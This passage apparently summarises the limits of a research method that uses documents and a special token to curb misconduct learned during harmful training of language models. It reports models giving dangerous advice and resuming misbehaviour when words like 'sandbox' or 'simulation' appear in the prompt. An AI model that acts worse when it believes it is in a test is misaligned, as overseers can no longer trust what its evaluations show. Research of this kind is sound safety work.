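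The method's results were hard to reproduce in other conditions. When the reward also covered following formatting instructions, the simple prompt worked better than the documents. In tests with SFT on harmful advice, the documents were ineffective in a 30-billion-parameter model and had mixed effects in one with 550 billion. Increasing the documents from 300 million to 1.8 billion tokens raised the rate of dangerous advice from 26% to 38%. Words such as "sandbox" or "simulation" in the system prompt brought back some of the misconduct, even without the special token. The developer has to put that token into the prompts during harmful training, so the method offers no protection against training that somebody else controls.
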